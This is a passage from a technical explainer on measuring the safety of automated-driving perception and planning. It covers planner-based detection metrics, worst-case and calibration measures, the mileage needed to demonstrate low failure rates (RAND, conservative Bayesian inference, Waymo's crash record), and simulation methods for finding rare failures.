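Another approach is to run the planner twice, once with the true objects and once with the detector's output, and compare the two plans. If the detector misses a parked car that the planner would have ignored anyway, the plan stays the same and the error is harmless.

*Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020) introduced a version called planning KL-divergence (PKL). It uses a planner, trained on recorded driving, that assigns probabilities to the car's future positions $x$. KL-divergence, written $D_{\text{KL}}$, measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero if they are identical. If $o^*$ are the true objects and $A(s)$ is the detector's output from the sensor data $s$, then

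$$\text{PKL} = \sum_{0<\Delta<T} D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_\theta(x_{t+\Delta}\mid o^*)\,\|\,p_\theta(x_{t+\Delta}\mid A(s))\big).$$

The sum runs over future moments up to a horizon $T$, and $\theta$ is the planner's parameters. *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (2020) shows how PKL can differ from mAP. For one detector, mAP was 0.49 when the car was stationary and 0.51 when it was moving very slowly, but PKL, for which lower is better, rose from 0.13 to 1.35. The detector found objects about equally well in both situations, but its errors changed the plan far more once the car was moving.

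A large change in the plan is not always dangerous, since a phantom object that makes the car slow down on an empty road also raises PKL. A dangerous miss can also score close to zero if the car happened to be braking for something else. Scores depend on the planner too, and *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) warns that they are comparable only when they come from the same planner. A supplier that sells a detector to several carmakers may therefore need a separate evaluation for each.

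### Averages and worst cases

Averaging can still hide rare disasters in all of these scores. Suppose the loss in an encounter is the speed at which the car hits a pedestrian, or zero if it stops in time. In 1,000 encounters, one car hits 50 pedestrians at 2 metres per second, and another hits ten at 10 metres per second. The average loss is 0.1 metres per second for both, although the second car's collisions are far more likely to kill.

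*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR), a measure from finance, averages only the worst cases. At level $\alpha$ it is the mean loss in the worst $1-\alpha$ share of encounters:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\int_\alpha^1 q_u\,du,$$

where $q_u$ is the loss that a share $u$ of encounters do not exceed. At the 99% level, the worst 1% is ten encounters, and CVaR is 2 metres per second for the first car and 10 for the second. At the 95% level it is 2 for both, because the second car's ten crashes are averaged with 40 harmless encounters. The level therefore has to match the rarity of the harm. For failures in one encounter out of 1,000 it would have to be about 99.9%, and a single encounter would then decide the result of a 1,000-encounter test.

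### Whether the corrected scores predict collisions

Researchers have tested some of these scores by running many models in a simulator and checking which score best predicts how the models drive. These tests are *closed-loop*, meaning the car's actions affect what happens next.

Schreier and colleagues trained eight types of laser-based detector, saved each at two stages of training, and connected all 16 versions to the same planner. With each version, the planner drove 36 simulated urban routes of about 1.5 kilometres. Liao and colleagues used a narrower test, in which a pedestrian crossed in front of a self-parking car that braked for anything it detected within range. They ran the test 100 times with each of 12 camera-based detectors. Their own metric gives higher scores to boxes that cover the whole object as seen from the car and are no farther away than the object, and they average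 it with a standard detection score.

More recent studies mostly test models that plan the whole drive. The studies predict a driving score that combines progress with penalties for collisions and other infractions. Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, compared 82 variants of one such model. They estimated the model's uncertainty by running it repeatedly with random parts switched off, and gave more weight to errors on inputs where it was uncertain. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) examines a score from the benchmark NAVSIM, which simulates a planned path for a few seconds in recorded traffic and checks for collisions, among other things.

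| Study | Outcome predicted | Correlation of standard score | Correlation of corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schreier and colleagues | Collisions | AP: 0.903 | Distance-weighted AP: 0.955; change in planned path: 0.770 |
| Liao and colleagues | Collisions | mAP: 0.699 | Coverage metric with standard score: 0.925 |
| Aich and colleagues | Driving score | Best earlier metric: about 0.61 | Uncertainty-weighted error: 0.69 |
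| *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* | Driving score | Distance from the human driver's path: 0.36, not significant | NAVSIM score: 0.90 |

The table omits the signs of the correlations, and the last row uses rank correlations.

The two collision studies support giving more weight to errors near the car. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because with 16 detectors a correlation of 0.90 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.74 to 0.97. Liao and colleagues also tested a metric of their own design, and ten of their 12 detectors were fine-tuned versions of existing models. The metric based on changes in the planned path did poorly, so using a planner does not necessarily make a score better at predicting crashes.

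The NAVSIM result comes from only eight methods and may not hold for similar models. *iPad* (2025) reports that, across 20 saved versions of a driving model, the offline collision and TTC scores correlated negatively with closed-loop performance. It suggests that the reason may be that the recorded road users could not react to the car. Aich and colleagues found that their weighting did not always help outside simulation. When a small radio-controlled car drove longer real routes, the unweighted error predicted its driving score better than the weighted error did.

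Training on a safety-weighted measure may also help. Liao, Cheng and colleagues trained a driving model with an added term that gives more weight to the parts of an object nearest the car (*Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, 2026). The share of planned paths that led to a collision fell from 0.111% to 0.078%. A standard detection score also fell, from 52.4% to 51.5%, so a developer choosing by that score would have rejected the safer version. But the test used recorded drives, so other road users could not react to the car.

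A high correlation makes a detection score useful for ranking detectors, but it does not give a collision rate. The same study tried to derive collision rates from the score for an intersection, and estimated that adding roadside sensors would cut collisions from 5.48 a year to 2.67. It acknowledges that this estimate rests on strong assumptions, including a linear relation between the detection score and collisions. Under that model, an intersection with 1.44 collisions a year would have none after the change, which is hard to believe. To show that a network fails in fewer than one in 1,000 encounters, developers still have to count failed encounters.

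### Confidence and calibration

It would be convenient if the network's own confidence could supply the failure rate. A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 90% of the reports it makes with a confidence of 0.9 are correct. To measure the mismatch, testers sort $N$ reports into bins by confidence and compute the *expected calibration error* (ECE),

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\big|,$$

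where $n_b$ is the number of reports in bin $b$, $\text{acc}(b)$ the share of them that are correct and $\text{conf}(b)$ their average confidence.

A detector with an ECE of zero can still be seriously miscalibrated in a particular condition. Suppose it makes 1,000 reports, all with a confidence of 0.9, and 900 are correct. Of the 800 it makes by day, 760 (95%) are correct, but of the 200 it makes at night, only 140 (70%) are. Its overall accuracy matches its confidence, but at night it is wrong three times as often as its confidence implies. If the car later makes half its reports at night, only 82.5% of them will be correct overall, and a confidence of 0.9 will be too high on average as well.

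The National Academies say that developers must calibrate a model for the conditions it meets after deployment. A common method, temperature scaling, divides the network's raw scores by a constant chosen to fit calibration data. It needs little data, and a car can repeat it while driving if the right answer soon becomes known, as happens when the car predicts another vehicle's path. But a single constant adjusts equal scores by the same amount by day and by night, so it cannot correct for a difference in how reliable those scores are.

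This kind of calibration also covers only the objects the detector reports. If the network produces no box for a pedestrian, that pedestrian has no confidence score, so a detector can have an ECE of zero and still miss one pedestrian in ten.

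## Estimating a failure rate from tests and operation

Once developers have decided what counts as a failed encounter, they can test the network and count. The limit in the pedestrian example is one failure in 1,000 encounters. If the network fails with probability $p$ in each encounter, independently of the others, the probability of $n$ encounters without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. Testers choose $n$ so that this probability is only 5%:

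$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

The approximation works because $\ln 0.05 \approx -3$ and $\ln(1-p) \approx -p$ when $p$ is small. A network with a failure rate higher than $p$ is even less likely to complete the run without a failure. So $3/p$ encounters without a failure support, with 95% confidence, the claim that the rate is below $p$.

| Claim | Failure-free testing needed |
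|---|---|
| The network misses fewer than one in 1,000 dangerous encounters | 3,000 encounters, or 300,000 hours of ordinary driving |
| The network mistakes fewer than one in 10 million harmless objects for a person | 30 million objects, or 3 million hours |
| The whole braking function causes fewer than 10⁻⁸ collisions per hour | 300 million hours |
| A failure condition in an aircraft occurs less than once in a billion hours | 3 billion hours |

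A hundred cars could supply the first amount in about four months of continuous driving. The last would take one aircraft 340,000 years.

The backup radar relaxes the network's limit from one failure in a million encounters to one in 1,000. This reduces road testing only if engineers can artificially create encounters where the network fails, or can argue on other grounds that the two sensors fail independently. The radar's own failure rate, also one in 1,000, has to hold in the encounters where the network fails, and testers need 3,000 such encounters to demonstrate it. A network that just meets its limit fails once per 1,000 encounters, so collecting 3,000 failures on the road takes 3 million encounters, as many as testing the two sensors together.

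A network whose true failure rate is below the limit can also fail the test. At half the limit, it has a 22% chance of completing $3/p$ encounters without a failure, and at a tenth of the limit it has a 74% chance. Testers can plan for this by allowing one failure in $4.7/p$ encounters or two in $6.3/p$. They have to fix the rule in advance, because a developer who repeats the test until it succeeds will eventually pass. Over 20 attempts, a network exactly at the limit has a 64% chance of passing at least once.

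### RAND's estimate

The best-known use of this arithmetic is a RAND study that Kalra and Paddock published in 2016, when no company had a large driverless fleet. *Driving to Safety* calculated how far automated cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. The US had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013, so showing with 95% confidence that automated cars have no higher a death rate would take $3/(1.09 \times 10^{-8})$, or about 275 million miles without a death.

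Showing an improvement of 20% takes far longer, because the number of deaths has to be large enough to separate a rate of 0.87 from one of 1.09. With a normal approximation, the distance is

$$n = \lambda\left(\frac{1.645}{\lambda_H - \lambda}\right)^2 \approx 5 \text{ billion miles},$$

where $\lambda_H$ is the human rate per mile and $\lambda$ is the rate 20% below it. At that rate the cars would cause about 43 deaths along the way. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, the test would have taken 225 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before the cars went on sale.

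*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises estimates by RAND, Mobileye and Volvo for using the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The error is small at 43 deaths, where the normal distribution gives an upper limit of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and an exact calculation gives 1.12. It matters more when there are zero to ten fatal crashes, the range the paper addresses.

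In a reply on a mailing list for safety engineers, Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, proposed counting crashes instead of deaths. Seat belts and airbags will still stop most crashes from becoming fatal, he argued, so the crash rate may be the better measure. About a million miles would then be enough, or 10,000 miles each for 100 cars. The human rates in RAND's study bear him out on the arithmetic:

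| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Event-free miles needed to match it |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million |
| Any crash, including estimated unreported ones | 382 | 0.8 million |

Estimating the death rate of automated cars from their crash rate assumes that they have the same ratio of deaths to crashes as human drivers. A car that avoids most small collisions but occasionally fails to detect a pedestrian at full speed would look safe by its crash count but kill more people than human drivers do.

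A fleet can now drive the mileage RAND calculated. Waymo, an Alphabet subsidiary that runs driverless taxis in US cities, drove about 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026. At that pace a fleet covers 275 million miles in under a year and a half, and 5 billion in 25 years. But Waymo drove most of these miles while carrying the public, whereas RAND asked how to show that a car is safe before release.

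### Adding what engineers knew before the test

The 95% in these calculations means that a network at the limit has only a 5% chance of passing. A network that passes can still have much less than a 95% chance of being good. Suppose developers submit 100 networks, of which 98 are exactly at the limit and two are nearly perfect. About five of the 98 will pass by luck, along with the two good ones, so most of the networks that pass are poor.

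An assessor who wants the probability that a network's failure rate is acceptably low needs a prior, which is a probability distribution over the possible failure rates before the test. Bayes' theorem then updates the prior with the test results. But if the test produces few or no failures, the answer depends heavily on the prior, and nobody can justify a complete distribution for the death rate of a new car. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses *conservative Bayesian inference* (CBI), which requires only the parts of the prior that the assessor can defend.

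Let $X$ be the unknown probability of a fatal event per mile. The assessor states two beliefs:

$$\Pr(X \le \epsilon) = \theta, \qquad \Pr(X \ge p_l) = 1.$$

The first is a confidence $\theta$ that the car already meets an engineering goal $\epsilon$, perhaps because a simple, verified safety system backs up the learned parts. The second is a lower bound $p_l$ on any car's failure rate, since tyres can burst even when the software is perfect. Infinitely many prior distributions fit these two statements. CBI finds the one that gives the least confidence in the claim $X \le p$ after $k$ fatal events in $n$ miles.

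Zhao and colleagues prove that this worst case puts all the probability on two points. One, $x_1$, lies between $p_l$ and $\epsilon$ and has probability $\theta$. The other, $x_3$, lies above $\epsilon$ and has probability $1-\theta$. The chance that a car with rate $x$ produces the observed record is proportional to $L(x) = x^k(1-x)^{n-k}$. For any claim $p$ weaker than the goal, the assessor's confidence is then at least

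$$\frac{\theta\,L(x_1)}{\theta\,L(x_1) + (1-\theta)\,L(x_3)}.$$

If there have been no deaths, the worst case is a good car that only just meets the goal ($x_1 = \epsilon$) and a bad car that only just breaks the claim ($x_3 = p$). Setting the confidence to 95% and solving for the distance gives

$$n \approx \frac{\ln\!\big(19\,(1-\theta)/\theta\big)}{p-\epsilon}.$$

With RAND's claim of $p = 1.09 \times 10^{-8}$, a goal 100 times stricter, and 90% prior confidence that the car meets that goal, the logarithm is 0.75 and the required distance is 69 million miles, a quarter of RAND's 275 million. If the prior confidence is 10%, the logarithm is 5.14 and the required distance rises to 476 million miles.

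CBI requires only 69 million miles mainly because the assessor is already 90% confident that the car is good. That is odds of nine to one, and the assessor needs 19 to one, so the road test only has to roughly double them. A car exactly as dangerous as a human driver would have a 47% chance of completing 69 million miles without a death, compared with a 5% chance over RAND's distance. CBI requires about the same distance as RAND when the prior confidence is 49%, and no driving at all when it is 95%. A regulator who accepts the 69 million miles is therefore relying mostly on the evidence behind the 90%. CBI makes that dependence visible, and it never supports a claim stricter than the goal, however far the car drives.

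If one death occurs, CBI with 90% prior confidence requires 3.9 billion miles to support a claim of 4.12 deaths per billion miles, while the ordinary formula requires $4.7/p$, or 1.15 billion. After a death, the worst case is that a good car would have the lowest death rate the analysis allows, which Zhao and colleagues set at $10^{-15}$ per mile. Such a car would almost never kill anyone, so the death is strong evidence that this car is a bad one. Nobody can measure that lower limit, but raising it a thousandfold cuts the required distance to about 2.2 billion miles.

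### Logs that do not record the type of failure

The results of conservative inference are conservative only relative to the evidence used, and operational logs are often incomplete. In August 2026, Salako and Muhammad studied the effect of one omission. Their example is a monitor that checks each manoeuvre an automated car proposes and either allows it or intervenes. The monitor can intervene needlessly (a false positive, with probability $P$) or allow a dangerous manoeuvre (a false negative, with probability $Q$). Finding out whether it was right can be laborious, because after it brakes, analysts have to reconstruct whether the predicted collision would have happened without the braking.

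If the log lists $k_1$ false positives and $k_2$ false negatives among $n$ decisions, the probability of that record is proportional to

$$P^{k_1}\,Q^{k_2}\,(1-P-Q)^{n-k_1-k_2}.$$

If it lists only $k$ failures, the assessor has to use

$$(P+Q)^{k}\,(1-P-Q)^{n-k}.$$

The assessor wants 95% confidence that the total failure rate $P+Q$ is below some bound. Salako and Muhammad assume 90% prior confidence that $P+Q$ is below $1.09 \times 10^{-10}$. They derive the worst-case confidence for both kinds of log under two versions of the floor. One version sets a minimum only for the total, and the other sets a minimum of $10^{-15}$ for each type of failure.

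As long as the monitor has never failed, all four combinations require the same amount of testing. The requirements differ if it fails once after a long run without failures. After about $9 \times 10^{11}$ correct decisions and one failure of unknown type, the monitor must make roughly $10^{10}$ more correct decisions before the assessor regains 95% confidence in the same bound. If the log records the type of failure, the monitor must make about $10^{13}$ more when each type has its own floor, and no number is enough when only the total has a floor.

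Recording failure types gives better information but requires more testing, because the worst-case prior makes the observed record as unlikely as possible for a good monitor. Without failure types, only the monitor's total failure rate can vary. A tiny rate makes the observed failure improbable, but it also makes the long clean run likely. With types, suppose the failure was a false positive. The prior can then give a good monitor a false-positive rate near zero and a false-negative rate as high as the goal permits. This makes the failure nearly impossible without making the clean run any more likely. If the prior can set the false-positive rate to zero, a single false positive rules out the good monitor altogether.

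An assessor who has a coarse log and uses the worst-case prior for it may therefore wrongly believe that no analysis of the same events could be more pessimistic. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) makes the general point that such conservatism is relative to the claim, the evidence and the statistical model. The remedy in the newer paper is to calculate the confidence for every way the $k$ failures could divide into the two types and use the lowest.

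The infinite answer comes from a very sceptical prior, and it's hard to believe that one false alarm in a trillion decisions should rule out a monitor permanently. Whatever the prior, it is useful for logs to record misses and false alarms separately. The pedestrian brake has a limit of one in 1,000 for misses and one in 10 million for false alarms. If its log recorded only "failure", an assessor checking the false-alarm limit would have to count every miss as a false alarm.

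### Waymo's 271 million miles

The largest record of driverless operation comes from Waymo, which publishes its crash data and a comparison with human drivers on its *Safety Impact* site. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The comparison counts every crash that involves a Waymo car, whoever was at fault.

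| Outcome | Crashes expected from human drivers | Waymo's crashes | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84% to 97% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

Most of the counts can be calculated from Waymo's published differences and percentages. The intervals are exact Poisson intervals for Waymo's counts and don't account for uncertainty in the human figures. Waymo's charts show intervals calculated with a related binomial method.

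These intervals account only for random variation. A fair comparison also depends on how well the human driving data match Waymo's driving. Waymo takes human crashes and mileage from the counties where it operates, counting only passenger vehicles on streets other than freeways. It weights the human rates by where its own cars drive, because busier districts have more crashes. For both human drivers and its own cars, it counts crashed vehicles per mile. Dividing the number of human crashes by the miles of all vehicles would understate the human rate, because an average crash involves 1.8 vehicles.

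Waymo must report even minor contact, whereas people fail to report an estimated 32% of injury crashes to the police. Waymo therefore adjusts the human injury-crash rate upward. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The airbag and serious-injury rates are not adjusted, so those comparisons probably understate the reduction slightly. The matching would have to overstate the human injury-crash rate by a factor of 5.6 to account for the whole difference.

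Independent researchers at IIHS found a smaller but still large effect when they compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with human driving in the same places and years. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. These counts cover crashes serious enough to report to the police, a lower threshold than injury. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that Waymo's rate was higher than the human rate in Austin, one of the four cities. Waymo's own figures for Austin show 84% fewer injury crashes over 21 million miles. Both results can be right, because they cover different periods and different kinds of crash.

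One objection is that many of the driverless cars are empty, while a human-driven car always contains someone who can get hurt. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars had no passenger for nearly half of their recent miles in California. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) measured the effect in federal crash reports from several operators. Someone was injured in 66% of crashes involving human-driven cars, 44% of those involving driverless cars with a passenger and 14% of those involving driverless cars without one. Empty cars accounted for about 42% of the apparent difference in severity.

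Waymo replies that its count includes injuries to people outside the car and that airbags deploy even in empty cars. A rough calculation supports the reply. If having passengers in every car had raised Waymo's injury crashes by the proportion Jang found, there would have been about 285 injury crashes instead of 183, which is still 72% below the human figure.

Another objection is that the human drivers in the comparison include drunk and distracted ones. Waymo acknowledges that it cannot calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles they drive. Its figures therefore do not show that its cars meet Britain's standard of a careful and competent driver. The nearest substitute is a study of insurance claims that Waymo conducted with the reinsurer Swiss Re, which compared Waymo with drivers overall and with drivers of newer cars. Across 25 million miles,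 Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of newer cars. The second comparison accounts for the advantage of modern safety equipment, but it still includes drunk drivers.

### Which severities the mileage can settle

Waymo has driven enough miles to settle the comparison with average drivers for injury crashes, airbag deployments and serious injuries across all five cities, where the intervals are far from zero. Some types of crash remain unsettled. For example, airbags deployed in nine head-on crashes, against 13 expected, which is not a statistically significant difference. Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes were front-to-rear collisions, whose rate was only 48% lower than for average drivers. The Waymo car was probably the one hit in most of them. In the serious rear-end crashes Jang studied, automated cars struck another vehicle about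 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle struck them, while human drivers struck and were struck equally often.

Waymo reports 100% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers in Atlanta, where its cars had none in 8.6 million miles. By the formula for failure-free testing, this only shows that their rate is below 0.35 per million miles. The human rate is 0.22, so the cars could be more dangerous than human drivers and still have had no such crash by luck. In Los Angeles, where the cars had none in 67 million miles, the upper limit is 0.045 against a human rate of 0.15, so the difference is unlikely to be due to luck.

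It is still unclear whether Waymo's cars reduce deaths, and the company says it lacks the mileage to test fatal crashes separately. At the national rate RAND used, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles. Even with no deaths, Waymo's record would fall just short of RAND's 275 million miles, and one death would raise the upper limit on its death rate to about 60% above the human rate. If Waymo's true death rate were 80% below the national rate, about 600 million miles would give it an 85% chance of demonstrating an improvement. It could reach that total within two years.

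The serious-injury result makes a lower death rate likely but doesn't show how much lower. About 6% of the injury crashes expected from human drivers were serious, compared with under 2% of Waymo's. Bishop's shortcut requires the ratio between severities to stay constant, but here it has already changed, for the better.

These figures describe whole vehicles, so none of them is a failure rate for a learned model. Other sensors, the planner and other road users prevent many errors from causing crashes. The figures also include crashes in which Waymo's software made no mistake.

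### Independence, software and conditions

All the calculations so far assume that trials are independent. Suppose testers collect 3,000 encounters on 100 drives, and the 30 encounters on each drive are so similar that the network either handles all of them or fails in all of them. The testers then have only 100 independent tests. If they see no failures, this supports a failure rate below 3%, whereas 3,000 independent tests would have supported one below 0.1%. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, explain that failures cluster because the inputs that cause them lie close together, and a system that enters a region of such inputs tends to stay there for a while.

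Correlation between test outcomes can even make a clean record reduce confidence in a system. Salako and Muhammad repeated their analysis with a model in which each outcome can depend on the previous one, and assumed that the assessor had some doubt about independence. Confidence that the failure rate was below 1% rose at first as correct decisions accumulated, but then fell towards zero. We would expect a very long clean run from a good monitor, but also from a bad one tested only in easy conditions. Testers can limit the problem by spreading tests across many drives, places and seasons.

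Independence is more plausible for Waymo's crashes because they happen to different cars in different cities, but all the cars share software, so a bad release would affect the whole fleet at once. Waymo pools the miles from every release, since dividing them would leave too few for each. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, notes that each release can change the risk abruptly, whereas the risk from human drivers changes slowly. A cumulative total would barely show such a change. If the latest 20 million miles had produced injury crashes at twice the average rate, Waymo's overall reduction would have fallen from 82% to 81%. The total is therefore good evidence about the programme so far but weak evidence about the version now on the road, so new evidence is needed after each change.

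The record also depends on where the cars drove. Analysts object that they drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). The comparison excludes freeways, and none of the five cities gets much snow. Human injury-crash rates in Waymo's benchmarks vary widely by city, from 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco.

Zhao and colleagues calculated how much a car's safety record in one city counts towards showing that it is safe in another. In their example, a car has driven 69 million miles in the first city without a death, which is enough for 95% confidence, under their assumptions, that it is as safe as a human driver there. If the assessor is certain that the second city is no more dangerous for the car, it needs no further testing. If the assessor is 99% confident of this, the car needs another 19 million miles without a death. At 80% confidence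 it needs 170 million, because the assessor's original 90% confidence in the design was for the first city and applies to the second only if the second is no more dangerous.

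## Searching simulations for rare failures

Evidence from road driving accumulates slowly, and every software release needs more of it. Engineers can use a simulator to test a release before it reaches the road, and in encounters too dangerous to stage with real people. But if they simulate ordinary traffic at random, they will still seldom see rare failures.

Suppose the pedestrian brake as a whole fails with probability $p$ per encounter, and engineers simulate $N$ encounters drawn at random from a model of real traffic. They estimate $p$ as the share of runs that end in failure. The standard deviation of that share is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$, so its relative standard error is

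$$\frac{1}{p}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{pN}}.$$

An error of 10% requires $pN = 100$, or about 100 failures. That takes 100 million runs at a rate of one failure in a million encounters, the limit for the whole braking system. Three million runs without a failure would show that the rate is below the limit, but would not measure the rate.

In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) simulated a self-driving truck on one cloud machine, and each run took about 47 seconds. At that speed, 100 million runs would take 150 years of machine time and cost about $1.6 million. A large company could spread the work over thousands of machines, but it would have to pay again for each release.

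### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* makes dangerous encounters more common in the test than in traffic, then gives each failure less weight to compensate. If an encounter $x$ has probability $\pi(x)$ in traffic and $q(x)$ in the test, the estimate from $n$ runs is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} I(x_i)\,\frac{\pi(x_i)}{q(x_i)},$$

where $I(x_i)$ is 1 if the run fails and 0 if it does not.

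Suppose a pedestrian steps out at the last moment in one encounter out of 100,000, and the car hits one in ten of these pedestrians and nobody else. The failure probability is then one in a million. If engineers make half of the test encounters late step-outs, these are 50,000 times as common as in traffic, so each crash counts as 1/50,000 of a crash. In 2,000 runs they will see about 100 crashes, which gives an estimate of about one in a million with a relative standard error of about 10%. Sampling encounters as often as they occur in traffic would take about 100 million runs to reach the same precision.

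The saving depends on knowing where the failures are. Suppose the car also hits one in a million of the other pedestrians, perhaps because of their clothing. The true failure probability is now two in a million, but the 1,000 ordinary encounters in the test will almost certainly include no such crash. The engineers will then report half the true rate, with a misleadingly small standard error. In the one test out of 1,000 that does include such a crash, the crash will have a weight of 2 and the estimate will jump to one in 1,000. The method is unbiased, meaning its estimates are correct on average over many tests, but nearly every individual estimate is too low.

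Engineers often don't know in advance which encounters to favour. The ideal test distribution would contain only failures, in proportion to their frequency in traffic, but constructing it requires knowing all the failures already. The *cross-entropy method* approaches it in rounds. Engineers pick a family of distributions $q_\theta$ with adjustable parameters $\theta$, run a sample, keep the most dangerous tenth, and fit the parameters to those runs:

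$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \arg\max_\theta \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{worst tenth}} \frac{\pi(x_i)}{q_{\text{old}}(x_i)}\,\ln q_\theta(x_i).$$

*Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) explains that each fit minimises the KL-divergence from a failure region that becomes rarer with each round. The next round samples from the fitted distribution.

For example, suppose the distance at which pedestrians step out is normally distributed with a mean of 50 metres and a standard deviation of 8, and the car hits anyone who steps out less than 12 metres ahead. That happens about once in a million encounters. Adjusting only the mean, the method moves it from 50 metres to 36, then 23, then 12. With the mean at 12 metres, about half of the runs end in a crash, and about 500 weighted runs estimate the failure probability to within 10%. But a distribution with one peak can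 concentrate on one kind of failure and miss another.

*Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha, 2019) used adaptive importance sampling to estimate accident probabilities for OpenPilot, a commercial driver-assistance system. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) trained a neural network to control the simulated traffic. The network learned when a nearby car should make a hostile manoeuvre and with what probability, while all other cars drove normally.

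They tested a simulated automated car on 400-metre drives along a two-lane highway. It crashed in 0.32% of runs with the trained traffic, about 20,000 times as often as in ordinary simulated traffic. They also ran 234 million simulations with ordinary traffic, and the weighted crash rates from the trained traffic agreed with these results for every type of crash, within the precision of the test. Reaching a relative standard error of about 18% took 190 million runs with ordinary traffic and 91,000 with trained traffic, a 2,100-fold speed-up. At a simulated roundabout, the speed-up was 2,370-fold.

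One of their training schemes also had the problem described above. It made the car crash more and more often during training, but the weighted estimate was too low. The researchers could detect the error because they had plain simulations to compare the estimate with. A developer who uses importance sampling because plain simulation would take too much computation can't make that comparison.

Members of the same group have since applied the approach to Autoware, an open-source driving system. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran about 3,500 laps of a simulated test town and estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. This was not a hard case for the method, because crashes were so frequent that plain simulation would have needed only about 33,000 miles for an error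 of 10%. But the test did reveal failures nobody had thought to look for. In one, Autoware got stuck after planning a path around a car that had edged into a small roundabout, a fault its developers fixed.

### Splitting

*Splitting* reaches a rare event through less rare stages. Let $d$ be the smallest distance between car and pedestrian during an encounter, and choose thresholds $d_1 > d_2 > \dots > d_K = 0$, where the last is a collision. The failure probability is then a product:

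$$p = P(d \le d_1)\prod_{k=2}^{K} P(d \le d_k \mid d \le d_{k-1}).$$

Engineers first simulate ordinary encounters and keep the 10% that came closest to a collision. They make small random changes to these runs, in a way that preserves the relative frequencies of traffic situations, and keep only the results that come at least as close to a collision as the runs they started from had to. They then take the closest 10% of these and repeat the process. With six stages that each have a probability of one in ten, they reach events with a probability of one in a million. If the runs were independent, 5,400 per stage, or 32,400 in all, would give an estimate of that probability with an error of 10%. In practice it takes more, because the altered runs resemble each other.

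According to *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020), splitting handles scenarios with many variables better than the cross-entropy method because it needs no formula for the test distribution. Practitioners consulted for *From Research to Practice* (2026) already use a version of splitting called subset simulation, but still named the number of variables as a key limitation.

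The stages also have to lead to the failure. If the car stops well short of everyone it detects but never detects people wearing reflective strips, finding encounters that are slightly closer than usual doesn't help the search choose which clothing to try next.

### Adaptive stress testing

Developers who want to fix failures need examples of them more than an estimate of their probability. *Adaptive stress testing* (AST) searches for the most likely sequence of events that ends in a failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, 2018) used it to find likely sequences leading to near-collisions in simulations of a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system.

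Warner and colleagues applied AST to the planner of a commercial self-driving truck. A car cuts in ahead of the truck, and at each time step $t$ the search adds an error $a_t$ to the truck's estimate of the car's position. A reinforcement-learning algorithm chooses the errors to maximise the total of these rewards:

$$r = \begin{cases} \log p(a_t) & \text{at each step before the end,} \\ 0 & \text{if the run ends in a collision,} \\ -\alpha - c\,d_{\min} & \text{if it ends without one.} \end{cases}$$

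Here $p(a_t)$ is the probability density of the error, $d_{\min}$ is the smallest distance to another vehicle, and $\alpha$ and $c$ are constants. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the most likely sequence scores highest among those that cause a collision. The distance term rewards near misses, which helps the search before it finds a collision.

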